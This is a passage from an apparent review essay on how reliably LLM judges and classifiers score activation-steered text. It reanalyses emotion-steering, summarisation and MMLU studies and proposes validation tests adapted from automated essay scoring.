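The agreement figures pool prompted, fine-tuned and steered text, and neither the paper nor its appendix breaks them down by method. The share of visibly steered text may be small. Only three of the five methods were steering methods, and on the instruction-tuned models their output was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. That leaves the three steering methods on the four base models, which account for 12 of the 48 combinations of model and method if the sample included unaltered models, or 12 of 40 if it didn't. A random sample of 1,188 texts would contain about 300 to 360 from these 12 combinations, and not all of those would be badly damaged.

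The overall fluency match rate between the judge and people was 84.5%, but the rate on text from steered base models could be much higher or lower, and the published figures don't show which. If these texts made up a quarter of the sample, a match rate of 92% on the other texts would imply only 62% on steered base models, while a rate of 82% on the others would imply 92%.

Pooling steered and unsteered texts can also produce a respectable kappa for a judge that is useless for comparing steered texts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person and a judge label equal numbers of unsteered and steered texts as either fluent or broken. Each labels 95% of the unsteered texts and 10% of the steered texts fluent, choosing at random and independently of the other within each group. Kappa is 0 within each group, because they agree only as often as chance predicts. In the pooled data they agree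 86% of the time, chance predicts about 50%, and kappa is 0.72. The judge's labels reflect the overall damage from steering, but they don't show which steered texts are better than others, which a researcher needs to know when choosing between steering strengths.

Real judges aren't this bad, since text stuck in a loop is easy to tell apart from a decent paragraph even when the same method produced both. Judges' good results on coarse categories come from samples with more steered text. Fan and colleagues got a kappa of 0.83 for three broad outcomes on a sample of 100 steered responses from each combination of model and method, with no prompted or fine-tuned text to make the task easier. The 94% accuracy in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* comes from a sample that deliberately included enough texts from each of the judge's categories, so corrupted text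 wasn't rare.

The results for fluency are weaker. The 73% agreement in *Steering Without Breaking* comes from a sample balanced across the judge's five fluency grades. That balancing may partly explain why the figure is lower than Macocco and colleagues' 84.5%, though matching is also harder on a five-point scale. The two annotators initially disagreed about at least one quality in 47 of the 100 texts and settled those cases by discussion.

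The human study by Xenos and colleagues is closer in design. It used grades from 0 to 2 and covered four steering methods and an unsteered model. Across 296 responses, the rank correlation between human grades and those of the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was 0.548 for both the concept and the instruction, but only 0.194 for fluency. People gave 77% of the responses a 2 for fluency, while the judge gave 59% a 1.

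Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter standard and the lack of variation in the human grades. A simpler explanation may also contribute: the human raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. Where several people rated the same response, their fluency grades matched 71% of the time. If each person gives about 77% of responses a 2, their grades would match roughly 62% to 65% of the time by chance. No judge could correlate strongly with grades that noisy, so the study is poor evidence of whether the judge grades fluency well or badly.

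The judge and the people ranked all five conditions in the same order on the overall score. That is reassuring for differences as large as these, but the researchers had used the judge's own scores to choose the steering strengths that produced the responses. They also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, for which they considered successful steering indistinguishable from damaged text.

The judges' standards differ too, even with nearly the same rubric. OLMo2 gave the instruction-tuned models' text average fluency grades close to 2, whereas Qwen2.5 gave most responses a 1, and the prompted models in *MetaSteer* averaged about 1.1. The texts were different, so the judges' standards don't explain the whole gap. The order of the prompt may also contribute, because a judge that has to list awkward phrases before grading will probably find some. One judge may give a 1 to prose that another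 would give a 2, so a researcher who changes judges partway through a project can't compare the scores before and after.

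## Emotion steering rated by 190 readers

Testing whether a judge gets worse as steering gets stronger requires human ratings at every strength, because a single agreement figure for a mixed sample of steered text can't show the change. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025) tested eight strengths and collected human ratings at each.

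Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) had already used human raters in *Plug and Play Language Models*, where they altered GPT-2's activations to make its text strongly positive or negative. People's average fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, while perplexity barely changed (42.1 to 41.8), so anyone relying on perplexity alone would have missed the damage. But the researchers compared steered text with unsteered text, rather than text steered at a series of strengths.

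### Six emotions at eight strengths

Diallo and colleagues steered a Llama 3 model toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, at strengths from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. They derived the steering vectors from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The 19 prompts ranged from describing a piece of art to rewriting a famous film scene from a fish's perspective.

Each of the 190 readers was randomly assigned one prompt and rated all 48 answers to it in random order. Every answer had ten raters. Six of the 48 were copies of the same unsteered answer, one for each emotion. For each answer, readers rated the intensity of all six emotions and the text's comprehensibility, each from 0 to 7.

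Two automatic judges scored the same answers. One was an emotion classifier, which Hartmann describes in *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*. It was trained on about 16,000 labelled texts, including tweets, Reddit comments and television dialogue, and picked the correct label out of seven for 66% of test texts it had not seen, compared with 14% for guessing. The other was the Llama model that wrote the answers, which graded their comprehensibility from 1 (clear and logical) to 10 (nonsensical).

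The classifier isn't fully independent of the rest of the experiment. Its training data included GoEmotions, the source of the steering vectors. If the disgusted comments in GoEmotions share a habit of wording that has little to do with disgust, the vector could add that habit to the answers and the classifier could score it as disgust. The training data also included ISEAR, a collection of people's accounts of emotional experiences. The researchers used ISEAR texts to screen readers, admitting only those who identified the main emotion in at least three. This favoured readers who agree with labels the classifier had learned from.

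### What the 0.776 measures

The mean correlation of 0.776 between human and model-based ratings is for emotional intensity, according to the results section, although the abstract describes it as a correlation between *quality* ratings. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the readers' ratings and the classifier's scores at each of eight strengths, then correlated the two sets of averages. They report no such correlation for comprehensibility, so the 0.776 is not evidence about Llama's grades.

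| Emotion | Correlation of classifier and readers, over eight averages | Reliability of one reader | Reliability of the mean of ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.973 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Sadness | 0.971 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Joy | 0.813 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Anger | 0.758 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Surprise | 0.157 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. The abstract reports high reliability, with a range of 0.71 to 0.87. That range is for averages of ten readers' ratings and excludes the emotion surprise.

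The low correlation for surprise is probably due to weak steering rather than a fault in the classifier. Readers' average rating fell only slightly, from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength, and the classifier's score also barely changed. When both sets of scores are nearly flat, their correlation mostly reflects noise. Including surprise lowers the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.776, even though both the ratings and the classifier's scores indicated that steering had failed.

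### The steering strength as a judge

The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because each human average covers 190 ratings. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between readers and between prompts, leaving mainly the effect of steering strength. Any other quantity that rises with strength will correlate with the human averages.

A judge that ignored the text and returned only the steering strength would correlate with readers' ratings slightly better than the classifier does. Calculated from the averages in the paper's appendix, the correlation between the eight strengths and readers' ratings of the target emotion is 0.98 for sadness, 0.97 for disgust and for fear, 0.96 for anger and 0.80 for joy. The mean across these five emotions is 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the classifier.

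The published correlations can't show how well the classifier scores single answers, though it does read the text and may well be good at this. A correlation of 0.985 is higher than even a perfect judge could be expected to reach on single answers in this study, because noise in the ratings limits the correlation to about the square root of their reliability. For disgust, that limit is 0.66 against one reader and 0.93 against the mean of ten.

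Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, measured both kinds of agreement. They had people rate 640 sentences that eight systems had rewritten to be more or less formal, and compared three automatic scorers with those ratings. The scorers' averages for the eight systems correlated with people's at 0.93 to 0.97, but on single sentences the scorers ordered only about 66% to 71% of pairs the way people did. One scorer, a classifier that told formal from informal text with only 58.6% accuracy (guessing would give about 50%), still had a correlation of 0.93 over system averages.

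The scorers' agreement with people also tended to fall when Lai and colleagues compared only the top few systems, which were similar in quality. An experimenter choosing between steering strengths of 0.15 and 0.20 has the same problem. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in machine translation, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, correlates with human ratings above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences.

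A classifier that follows the trend in average human ratings is good enough for testing whether a vector makes text more fearful on average, but not for picking the best of several answers, filtering out bad ones or explaining why one prompt resists steering.

Smaller studies have compared judges with people on single outputs. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), three reviewers and a judge compared 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. Kappa between the judge and the reviewers' majority verdict was 0.62. Jafari and colleagues had one person score 50 outputs, and the intraclass correlation between those scores and GPT-4o-mini's was about 0.70. The version they used measures consistency, so a judge that always scored one point too high could still get a perfect result. Both figures are well below 0.985 but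 are better evidence about single outputs.

Diallo and colleagues could use their data to run a much larger check of this kind. They have ten ratings for each of about 800 answers, so they could correlate the classifier's scores with the answers' average ratings separately at each steering strength. Differences in strength couldn't inflate those correlations, because every answer in a given comparison would have been steered at the same strength.

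### Near the top of the classifier's scale

At a strength of 0.35, the classifier's scores for disgust, fear and joy were close to 1, their maximum. Readers' average ratings never reached 5 out of 7 for any emotion. The spread of the ratings casts doubt on Diallo and colleagues' suggestion that people avoid the top of the scale. Disgust ratings at 0.30 had a mean of 4.60 and a standard deviation of 2.64. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 7 would have a standard deviation of 2.02, so many of the actual ratings must have been near 0 or 7. The average stayed below 5 because readers disagreed or because some prompts produced much more disgust than others.

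The classifier's score is the estimated probability that an emotion is the right label, so a text can score high for joy by being clearly joyful without being intensely joyful. Hartmann's own example, "I love this!", gets 0.977 for joy, so a page of ecstatic prose could score at most 0.023 higher.

This can mislead an experimenter choosing a steering strength. Readers' joy ratings peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and dropped to 3.83 at 0.35, while the classifier's score at 0.35 was still near its maximum. Converting the classifier's probabilities to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, would spread out the scores near 1. For example, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is 0.04 in probability but 1.65 in log-odds. The experimenter would still have to check whether readers notice a difference between texts with these scores.

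Other comparisons with human ratings show that a judge can exaggerate or understate the effect of steering, depending partly on how its scale works. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of texts for emotion and fluency. Their choices broadly matched GPT-4o's, but showed smaller margins between steering methods. In a study by Dathathri and colleagues, a classifier trained on film reviews showed a smaller effect than people did. Steering raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6% according to people, but only from 52.2% to 64.4% according to the classifier. People could answer that neither text in a pair had the sentiment, whereas a classifier that has to call every text positive or negative will give about half of neutral texts the intended label.

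### Anger scored as disgust

The paper contradicts itself about anger. According to one passage, the classifier barely detects it, with a score that rises from about 0.05 to 0.2. According to another, readers perceive less anger than the classifier does once the steering strength reaches about 0.20. Readers' average ratings support the first passage, because they rose from 0.91 to 3.10, which is 44% of the way up their scale and more than twice the classifier's 0.2.

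The classifier seems to have scored much of the missing anger as disgust. As the researchers steered toward anger, its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Its seven scores always add up to 1, so this left less than 0.5 for anger and everything else combined. Readers rated each emotion on a separate scale, so they could give several emotions high ratings. At the highest steering strength, their average ratings for these texts were 3.10 for anger, 2.68 for disgust and 1.73 for sadness. They rated anger above disgust at every strength, but an experimenter who relied on the classifier would conclude that the anger vector mainly produces disgust.

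Steering toward disgust also raised readers' anger ratings from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30, and steering toward fear raised their sadness ratings from 1.18 to 2.28. But the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell, except for disgust in angry texts.

One of the published examples shows why readers might choose more than one emotion. The model is prompted to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Without steering, the family shares spaghetti and watches television. With steering toward anger at a strength of 0.20, the children have to wear the same clothes every day, the mother can't afford a washing machine, and the father comes home exhausted and drinks beer. A reader could reasonably call this text angry, sad or both.

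A classifier that divides one total among seven labels leaves out much of any second emotion in a text. If the construct is the text's emotional tone, this is what Messick called construct underrepresentation. Steering researchers often want to claim that a vector changes the target emotion and little else. Because of this omission, the classifier's scores could support that claim even when readers perceive several emotions changing at once.

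### When the text became harder to follow

Comprehensibility stayed nearly level up to a strength of about 0.15 and then fell, most steeply for disgust and surprise. These are the readers' averages for text steered toward disgust:

| Strength | Disgust | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 |
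| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 |

Average joy ratings for identical copies of the unsteered answer ranged from 2.39 to 2.57, so the small dip in comprehensibility at 0.15 may be noise, but the drop at 0.20 is too large to dismiss that way. Most of the increase in disgust came above 0.15, so steering weak enough to keep the text clear increased disgust only modestly. From 0.25 to 0.35, readers found the text only slightly more disgusted but much harder to understand.

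Diallo and colleagues report that Llama's comprehensibility grades began to fall at about the same steering strength as the readers' ratings, and that Llama ranked the emotions in a consistent order. This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing curves that were each scaled to their own maximum, which hides any difference in overall leniency between Llama and the readers.

The readers and Llama also had different instructions. Readers got only the word "comprehensibility", which some may have taken to mean good grammar and others simple ideas. Llama's instructions were to rate clarity and logical coherence, and included "an angry cup of coffee" as an example of nonsense. But one of the 19 prompts is to describe a colour as if it were a person, and an angry red would be a good answer.

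Llama graded its own writing, which adds another uncertainty. Jafari and colleagues point out that steering researchers often use one model both to generate text and to evaluate it. If Llama rates its usual wording as especially clear, it could grade the unsteered answers too high and make the damage from steering look larger than it is.

Of the simple word statistics, lexical density (the proportion of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) matched the comprehensibility curves most closely. Entropy, which is higher when a text uses a more varied vocabulary, came second. But lexical density rose for joy above a strength of about 0.25 while comprehensibility declined slightly, so it can't replace human ratings for every emotion.

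In preliminary experiments, strengths above 0.35 often produced badly degraded text, and the researchers left them out of the main study. Readers rated some heavily damaged answers, as the 2.77 for disgust shows, but none from the strengths at which the model broke down most often. At those strengths, Llama's grades might keep falling along with people's, or they might level off once the text just repeats simple, grammatical sentences.

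## Steered text that reads well but is wrong

Diallo and colleagues asked readers whether each text was comprehensible, but a text can be comprehensible and still be false. Some researchers tell their judge to ignore whether an answer is true. The coherence prompt in *Conditional misalignment* includes a note that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. The same prompt describes a score of 100 as an answer that "contains no hallucinations", so a judge can't follow both instructions when it grades a fluent but fabricated answer.

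Researchers often compare steering methods only on coherent text. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that its method's advantage over others is greatest among highly coherent responses. This comparison can't show whether the responses are true.

### Invented facts, then repetition

Braun and colleagues steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used separate vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 documents per setting. Summaries are useful here because anyone can check them against the original document.

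As steering strength increased, the summaries got worse in two stages. At first the models invented facts that fitted the quality they were steered toward. One news article covered the airline Finnair after the crash of flight MH17 in Ukraine. Without steering, a one-billion-parameter Llama wrote that critics had forced Finnair to backtrack on its claim that it didn't fly in Ukrainian airspace. At a positive-sentiment strength of 1.5, it wrote that people had praised Finnair, and that the airline "didn't fly over Ukraine airspace, which was a great relief for passengers". It also wrote that Finnair had sent sympathy to Singapore Airlines, although the aircraft belonged to Malaysia Airlines.

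At higher strengths the models repeated themselves. When Braun and colleagues steered the same Llama toward toxicity at strength 5, its summary of an article about British energy bills was a single swear word, repeated. False claims and incoherent wording can also appear in the same summary. At strength −1.5, the summary of that article reported "positive trends" in household energy, though bills had risen by 55%, and then lapsed into incoherent phrases such as "the happy and the growing aspects of the relationships".

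To measure the invention, the researchers checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand and counted contradictions of the article:

| Model | Steered quality | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

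These samples are small. If each contradiction came from a different summary, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 10 would arise by chance about one time in nine. Across both models and both directions, there were 26 contradictions in 100 summaries steered for sentiment, compared with 5 in 50 unsteered ones, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance. Steering for readability gave 15 in 100. The lower count for readability makes sense because a model can simplify a gloomy article without changing its facts, but may have to invent facts to make it cheerful.

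The larger model's contradictions appeared at steering strengths that barely changed the overlap with the reference summaries. Overlap is a poor test of truth because a false summary can differ from a true one by very few words. Suppose a 100-word summary shares 40 words with its reference. Replacing two of those words, such as "criticised" and "Malaysia", lowers the overlap only from 40% to 38%.

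### Measures that disagree at high strength

Braun and colleagues measured how well the text kept to the topic in three ways, all based on counting topic words. All three scores rose steadily up to a steering strength of 2 and were lower at 5, because the text had broken down. They tested no strengths in between, so the scores could have started falling anywhere in that range. A falling target score is a useful warning, but here it came late. In other cases the score may not fall, because text that keeps repeating a phrase about carrots still contains the topic word.

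When the researchers both prompted and steered a three-billion-parameter Llama, two trained readability models gave contradictory scores above steering strength 2. The appendix reports a similar disagreement for the one-billion-parameter model, which they only steered. Between strengths 1 and 2, one readability model rated the summaries very slightly simpler, while the other's estimate of their difficulty rose from school grade 10.2 to 11.1, and the spread of its estimates nearly doubled, from 5.6 to 10.9.

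The paper's main table averages the two scores, which hides this disagreement. One score rises as text gets simpler and the other falls, so when both models rate a text as simpler than before, the changes partly cancel out in the average.

The appendix also reports that the automatic measures correlate strongly with GPT-5-mini's grades on a sample of 250 summaries. Calculating from its averages at the eleven steering strengths gives correlations of 0.99 for faithfulness to the article, 0.98 for fluency and 0.96 for readability. But the absolute value of the steering strength correlates with GPT-5-mini's faithfulness grades at −0.98. The faithfulness correlation therefore has the same weakness as those for Diallo and colleagues' emotion classifier, and doesn't show that either measure can identify the false summaries at a given strength.

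GPT-5-mini's grades also fail to show the two stages:

| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Fluency fell faster than faithfulness, but if invention came first, faithfulness should have fallen while fluency held up. GPT-5-mini may have missed some inventions. The type of steering could also be a reason. These summaries were probably steered for readability, because their readability grades change sharply with steering strength, and readability steering produced fewer inventions in the hand count. If so, nobody has checked the judge on sentiment steering, where it would have had the most inventions to find. The evidence for the two stages therefore comes only from the examples, which are convincing, and a small hand count.

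### Exam answers as an outside check

Exam questions allow a cleaner test because they can be scored with an answer key instead of a judge. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three from each of its 57 subjects. The models reasoned in writing before answering. Each question was combined with 14 steering requests, such as "be funny" or "be concise and direct".

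The researchers steered the model with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes examples that do and don't fit the request, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes those features' values. For comparison, the researchers put the same request in the prompt, and tried both methods together. GPT-4o-mini graded each response from 1 to 5 on behaviour (how well it fitted the request) and on coherence.

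| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

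Prompting for the behaviour was about as accurate as asking the question alone. Someone who looked only at the behaviour grades would have preferred steering for both models and missed accuracy losses of 20 and 13.5 percentage points.

The coherence grade fell sharply for both models, so a researcher could have seen from it that something was wrong, but not how much accuracy the models had lost. Each point of lost coherence corresponded to about 8 points of lost accuracy in the smaller model and about 13 in the larger. A researcher who applied the smaller model's ratio to the larger model would have predicted a loss of 9 points instead of 13.5.

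Coherence predicted the correctness of single answers much less well. Its correlation with correctness was about 0.30 for each model, so it explained roughly 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. Responses with the top coherence grade were still wrong 10% to 30% of the time. Many of those errors probably had nothing to do with steering, because the models also got questions wrong without it, but a coherence filter would have passed them all. Sprejer and colleagues adapted their coherence scale from one for student writing. The scale describes clear ideas, smooth flow and suitable structure, and an argument for the wrong option can have all of these.

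Even the 0.30 correlation may overstate how well coherence predicts correctness among responses that give an answer. The researchers counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong and report that these were usually incoherent, so some of the correlation comes from broken responses that never reached an answer. The accuracy figures also count both wrong and missing answers as failures. If a fifth of the smaller model's steered responses had no marked answer, its 46.3% overall accuracy would correspond to about 58% on the answers it did give.

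The experiment used only Auto Steer's default strength, so a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less. Nobody compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with human grades, but this doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

### Which check finds which error

Repetition, such as a page of "and and and", is easy to catch with a count of distinct word pairs, a human reader, or a decent LLM judge. The Finnair summary would probably pass all of these checks. Its sentences are grammatical, its tone suits a news report, and its few repeated phrases wouldn't stand out among human-written summaries. A detector of off-distribution text would find little to flag, because false sentences about airlines look much like true ones. Finding the error requires comparing the summary with the article. For questions without a source document, an evaluator can compare the response with a known right answer or use a truthfulness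 judge trained on the answers to a fixed set of questions.

The accuracy check also has to use the text being studied. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the models' open-ended responses had become incoherent. A researcher who relied on MMLU would have concluded that steering was harmless. Sprejer and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the answer at the end of the same written reasoning that the judge graded.

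A steering method can pass the accuracy tests used to choose its settings and still make a model less accurate on another task. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models toward and away from seven behaviours, choosing settings that kept the drop in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 6.63%, so a check of how well the models predicted ordinary prose would have suggested very little damage. However, the maths test used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings.

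### Larger models

Steering harms larger models less, which is the best reason to worry less. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. In their hand count, sentiment steering added five or six contradictions per 25 summaries for the one-billion-parameter Llama and two or three for the eight-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Mind the Performance Gap* also lost less accuracy and coherence than the smaller model from the same family. Today's best models are far larger than those in either study, so the problem could be milder still in them.

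However, the same steering strength may not change every model's activations by the same proportion. Raj points out that typical activation sizes differ between layers and models, and therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations it changes. Adding a vector of length 10 to activations of length 50 is a 20% change, but adding it to activations of length 200 is a 5% change. Braun and colleagues computed each vector from the model's own activations, which should correct for some of this, but they didn't equalise the relative size of the change. Weaker steering could therefore explain some of the larger models' robustness.

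Steering can also make fairly large models invent a great deal. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested this with questions about who wrote academic papers. Steering raised the rate of false attributions from 10% to 70% in Qwen3-32B and from 36% to 82% in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers built each model's vector from the difference between papers the model attributed correctly and papers it got wrong, so the vector targeted this weakness. But random vectors of the same size also raised Qwen's rate, to between 30% and 48%. A vector meant to change tone or personality might therefore damage recall too, even in a model of this size.

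Greater robustness could also make the remaining errors harder to see, because a larger model may keep writing clear prose at strengths where it has begun to get facts wrong. Sprejer and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the larger model lost more accuracy for each point of coherence it lost, but they tested only two models at one default setting, which is too few to establish a trend.

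## Tests for a judge before it scores steered text

Testing companies have rules for deciding when a scoring program is good enough to use, and many of these rules also suit judges of steered text. The best-known come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer. They call for evidence that the program suits the purpose of the test, agrees with human graders, produces scores that relate sensibly to independent measures, works across different tasks, and treats subgroups of examinees fairly. The detailed guidelines are for high-stakes exams in which the program works alongside people. A judge in a steering experiment usually works alone, which is a reason to hold it to at least the same standard of accuracy.

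### The thresholds and how one judge does on them

Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*, reviewed 16 sources on automated scoring and list the framework's numerical limits:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa between program and person | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall from the kappa between two people | At most 0.10 |
| Gap between the program's average score and people's | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
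| The same gap within any subgroup | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the 0.70 threshold. If 0.70 is treated as a correlation, its square is 0.49, so the program accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. The limit on how far the program's agreement with people can fall below their agreement with each other rules out a program that reaches 0.70 on a task where people agree at 0.90.

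Macocco and colleagues published enough to try the kappa limits on a judge of steered text, with their average human agreement of 0.82 as the benchmark:

| Grade | Kappa between judge and person | Shortfall from 0.82 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.779 | 0.04 | Passes both limits |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 0.20 | Fails both |
| Following the instruction | 0.456 | 0.36 | Fails both |

These are linear kappas, though, and the 0.70 limit is for quadratic ones. Linear kappa counts a two-point disagreement twice as heavily as a one-point disagreement, and quadratic kappa four times as heavily. The published counts give only a range for each quadratic kappa. The value for following the instruction can't exceed 0.67, so that grade fails on either version. Concept lies between 0.68 and 0.84, and fluency between 0.56 and 0.78. If people and the judge had each given 85% of the texts a 2, 5% a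 1 and 10% a 0, fluency would pass with a quadratic kappa of about 0.75. The fluency grade's failure is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

The benchmark is also uncertain, because the 0.82 comes from only 30 texts and is an average over all the grades. If it behaved like an ordinary correlation, its 95% interval would be about 0.65 to 0.91. If human agreement were 0.65, the fluency grade would be within 0.10 of it, and if human agreement were 0.91, the concept grade would not be.

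The limit on average scores is easier to apply to the study by Xenos and colleagues. Its human raters graded fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did. Since 77% of the human grades were 2s, their standard deviation must be between 0.42 and 0.84. The gap is therefore 0.39 to 0.78 standard deviations, at least two and a half times the limit.

A judge can also meet these limits and still be poor. Casabianca and colleagues mention an exam question on which a program had a kappa of 0.86 and an average gap of only 0.01, but did badly on a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

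$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (M-T)^2}{\text{variance of } T}$$

$M$ is the program's score and $T$ is the average grade a text would get from a very large number of people. The program's PRMSE was 0.25, where a perfect program would get 1 and one that gives every text the overall average would get 0.

We can't observe $T$ directly, but we can estimate the PRMSE if a second person grades some of the texts. Suppose human grades have a variance of 0.64 and two people's grades correlate at 0.75. Then 0.48 of the variance comes from real differences between texts and 0.16 from inconsistency between people. If the average squared difference between the judge's grade and one person's is 0.36, subtracting 0.16 leaves 0.20, and the PRMSE is 1 − 0.20/0.48, or 0.58. Unlike kappa, the PRMSE isn't lowered by noise in the human grades, which was a serious problem in the fluency ratings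 Xenos and colleagues collected.

### From exams to steering

Essay scoring supplies a precedent for most of what a steering experiment needs, but the practices require some changes:

| Test | Established in essay scoring | Proposed for steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | For each exam task | At each steering strength |
| Equal error across groups | For demographic groups | For steering methods and prompting |
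| Planted faults | Feeding in known atypical responses | Imitating the ways steering breaks text |
| Flags | Sending abnormal responses to people | Keeping flagged responses in the results |
| Independent reporting | Separate data for building and evaluating a program | A judge that didn't choose the strength |
| Outside criterion | Comparison with grades or other test scores | Accuracy measured in the same responses |

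The proposals in the last column are reasonable extensions, but steering research has no agreed standard, and no experiment has shown that a judge passing all six tests will be reliable.

### Agreement at each strength

People should grade a sample of texts at every steering strength whose results matter. The most useful figure is the judge's bias, meaning its average grade minus the average human grade for the same texts. If the differences between the two have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% margin of error for $n$ independent texts is $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.6$, estimating the bias to within 0.1 points takes

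$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.6}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 138 \text{ texts.}$$

A standard deviation of 0.6 is realistic for grades from 0 to 2. The counts from Macocco and colleagues imply typical differences of 0.44 points for fluency, 0.55 for the concept and 0.65 for following the instruction. Halving the margin to 0.05 would take about 553 texts, four times as many.

A judge fails this test when its bias changes with steering strength. Suppose the judge and people both give an average fluency grade of 1.8 at strength 1, but at strength 4 people give 1.0 and the judge gives 1.3. The judge's grades fall by 0.5 points when the real loss is 0.8, so an experimenter may accept a strength that they should reject. Pooling text from different strengths could hide this change in bias if most of the sample is weakly steered.

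The work is tedious but manageable. The 23 raters in the study by Xenos and colleagues each gave three grades to 17 or 18 responses in about half an hour, or about 1.7 minutes per response. At that pace, one person could grade 138 responses in about four hours, or 138 at each of seven strengths in about 27 hours. To measure human agreement, a second person needs to grade only some of the texts. In the exam data that Casabianca and colleagues used, only 568 of 11,532 test takers had a second human score.

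Current checks are often much smaller. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used one annotator, so it can't show how closely two people would agree. The annotator marked only 26 texts in the sample as on-concept, and the judge recognised 92% of them, presumably 24. The true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%.

A judge also needs a new check when the kind of text changes. Xenos and colleagues collected human ratings of single replies of up to 128 tokens, then used their judge on conversations of 20 turns, with up to 300 tokens per turn. By the judge's scores, the share of replies that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% to 13% under CAA, the difference-of-means method. The researchers attribute the drop to repetition loops, which are easy to recognise, so the result is probably right. The human ratings support the judge's finer distinctions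 between replies late in a conversation much less.

### Equal error across methods

A judge's bias can also differ between methods, which puts their ranking at risk. Essay-scoring researchers look for the same problem among examinees. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, studied the gaps between e-rater's scores and human scores for certain demographic groups taking the GRE. Steering methods and prompting can take the place of those groups. Here is an invented comparison with equal numbers of steered and prompted texts, in which human grades have a standard deviation of 0.8:

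| Method | Judge's average | Judge's bias | Bias in standard deviations | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1.25 | +0.25 | +0.31 | 1.00 |
| Prompting | 1.05 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 1.20 |

The judge's overall bias is +0.05 points, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is within the limit of 0.15. But its bias on each method exceeds the subgroup limit of 0.10, and correcting for these biases turns steering's apparent 0.20-point win into a 0.20-point loss.

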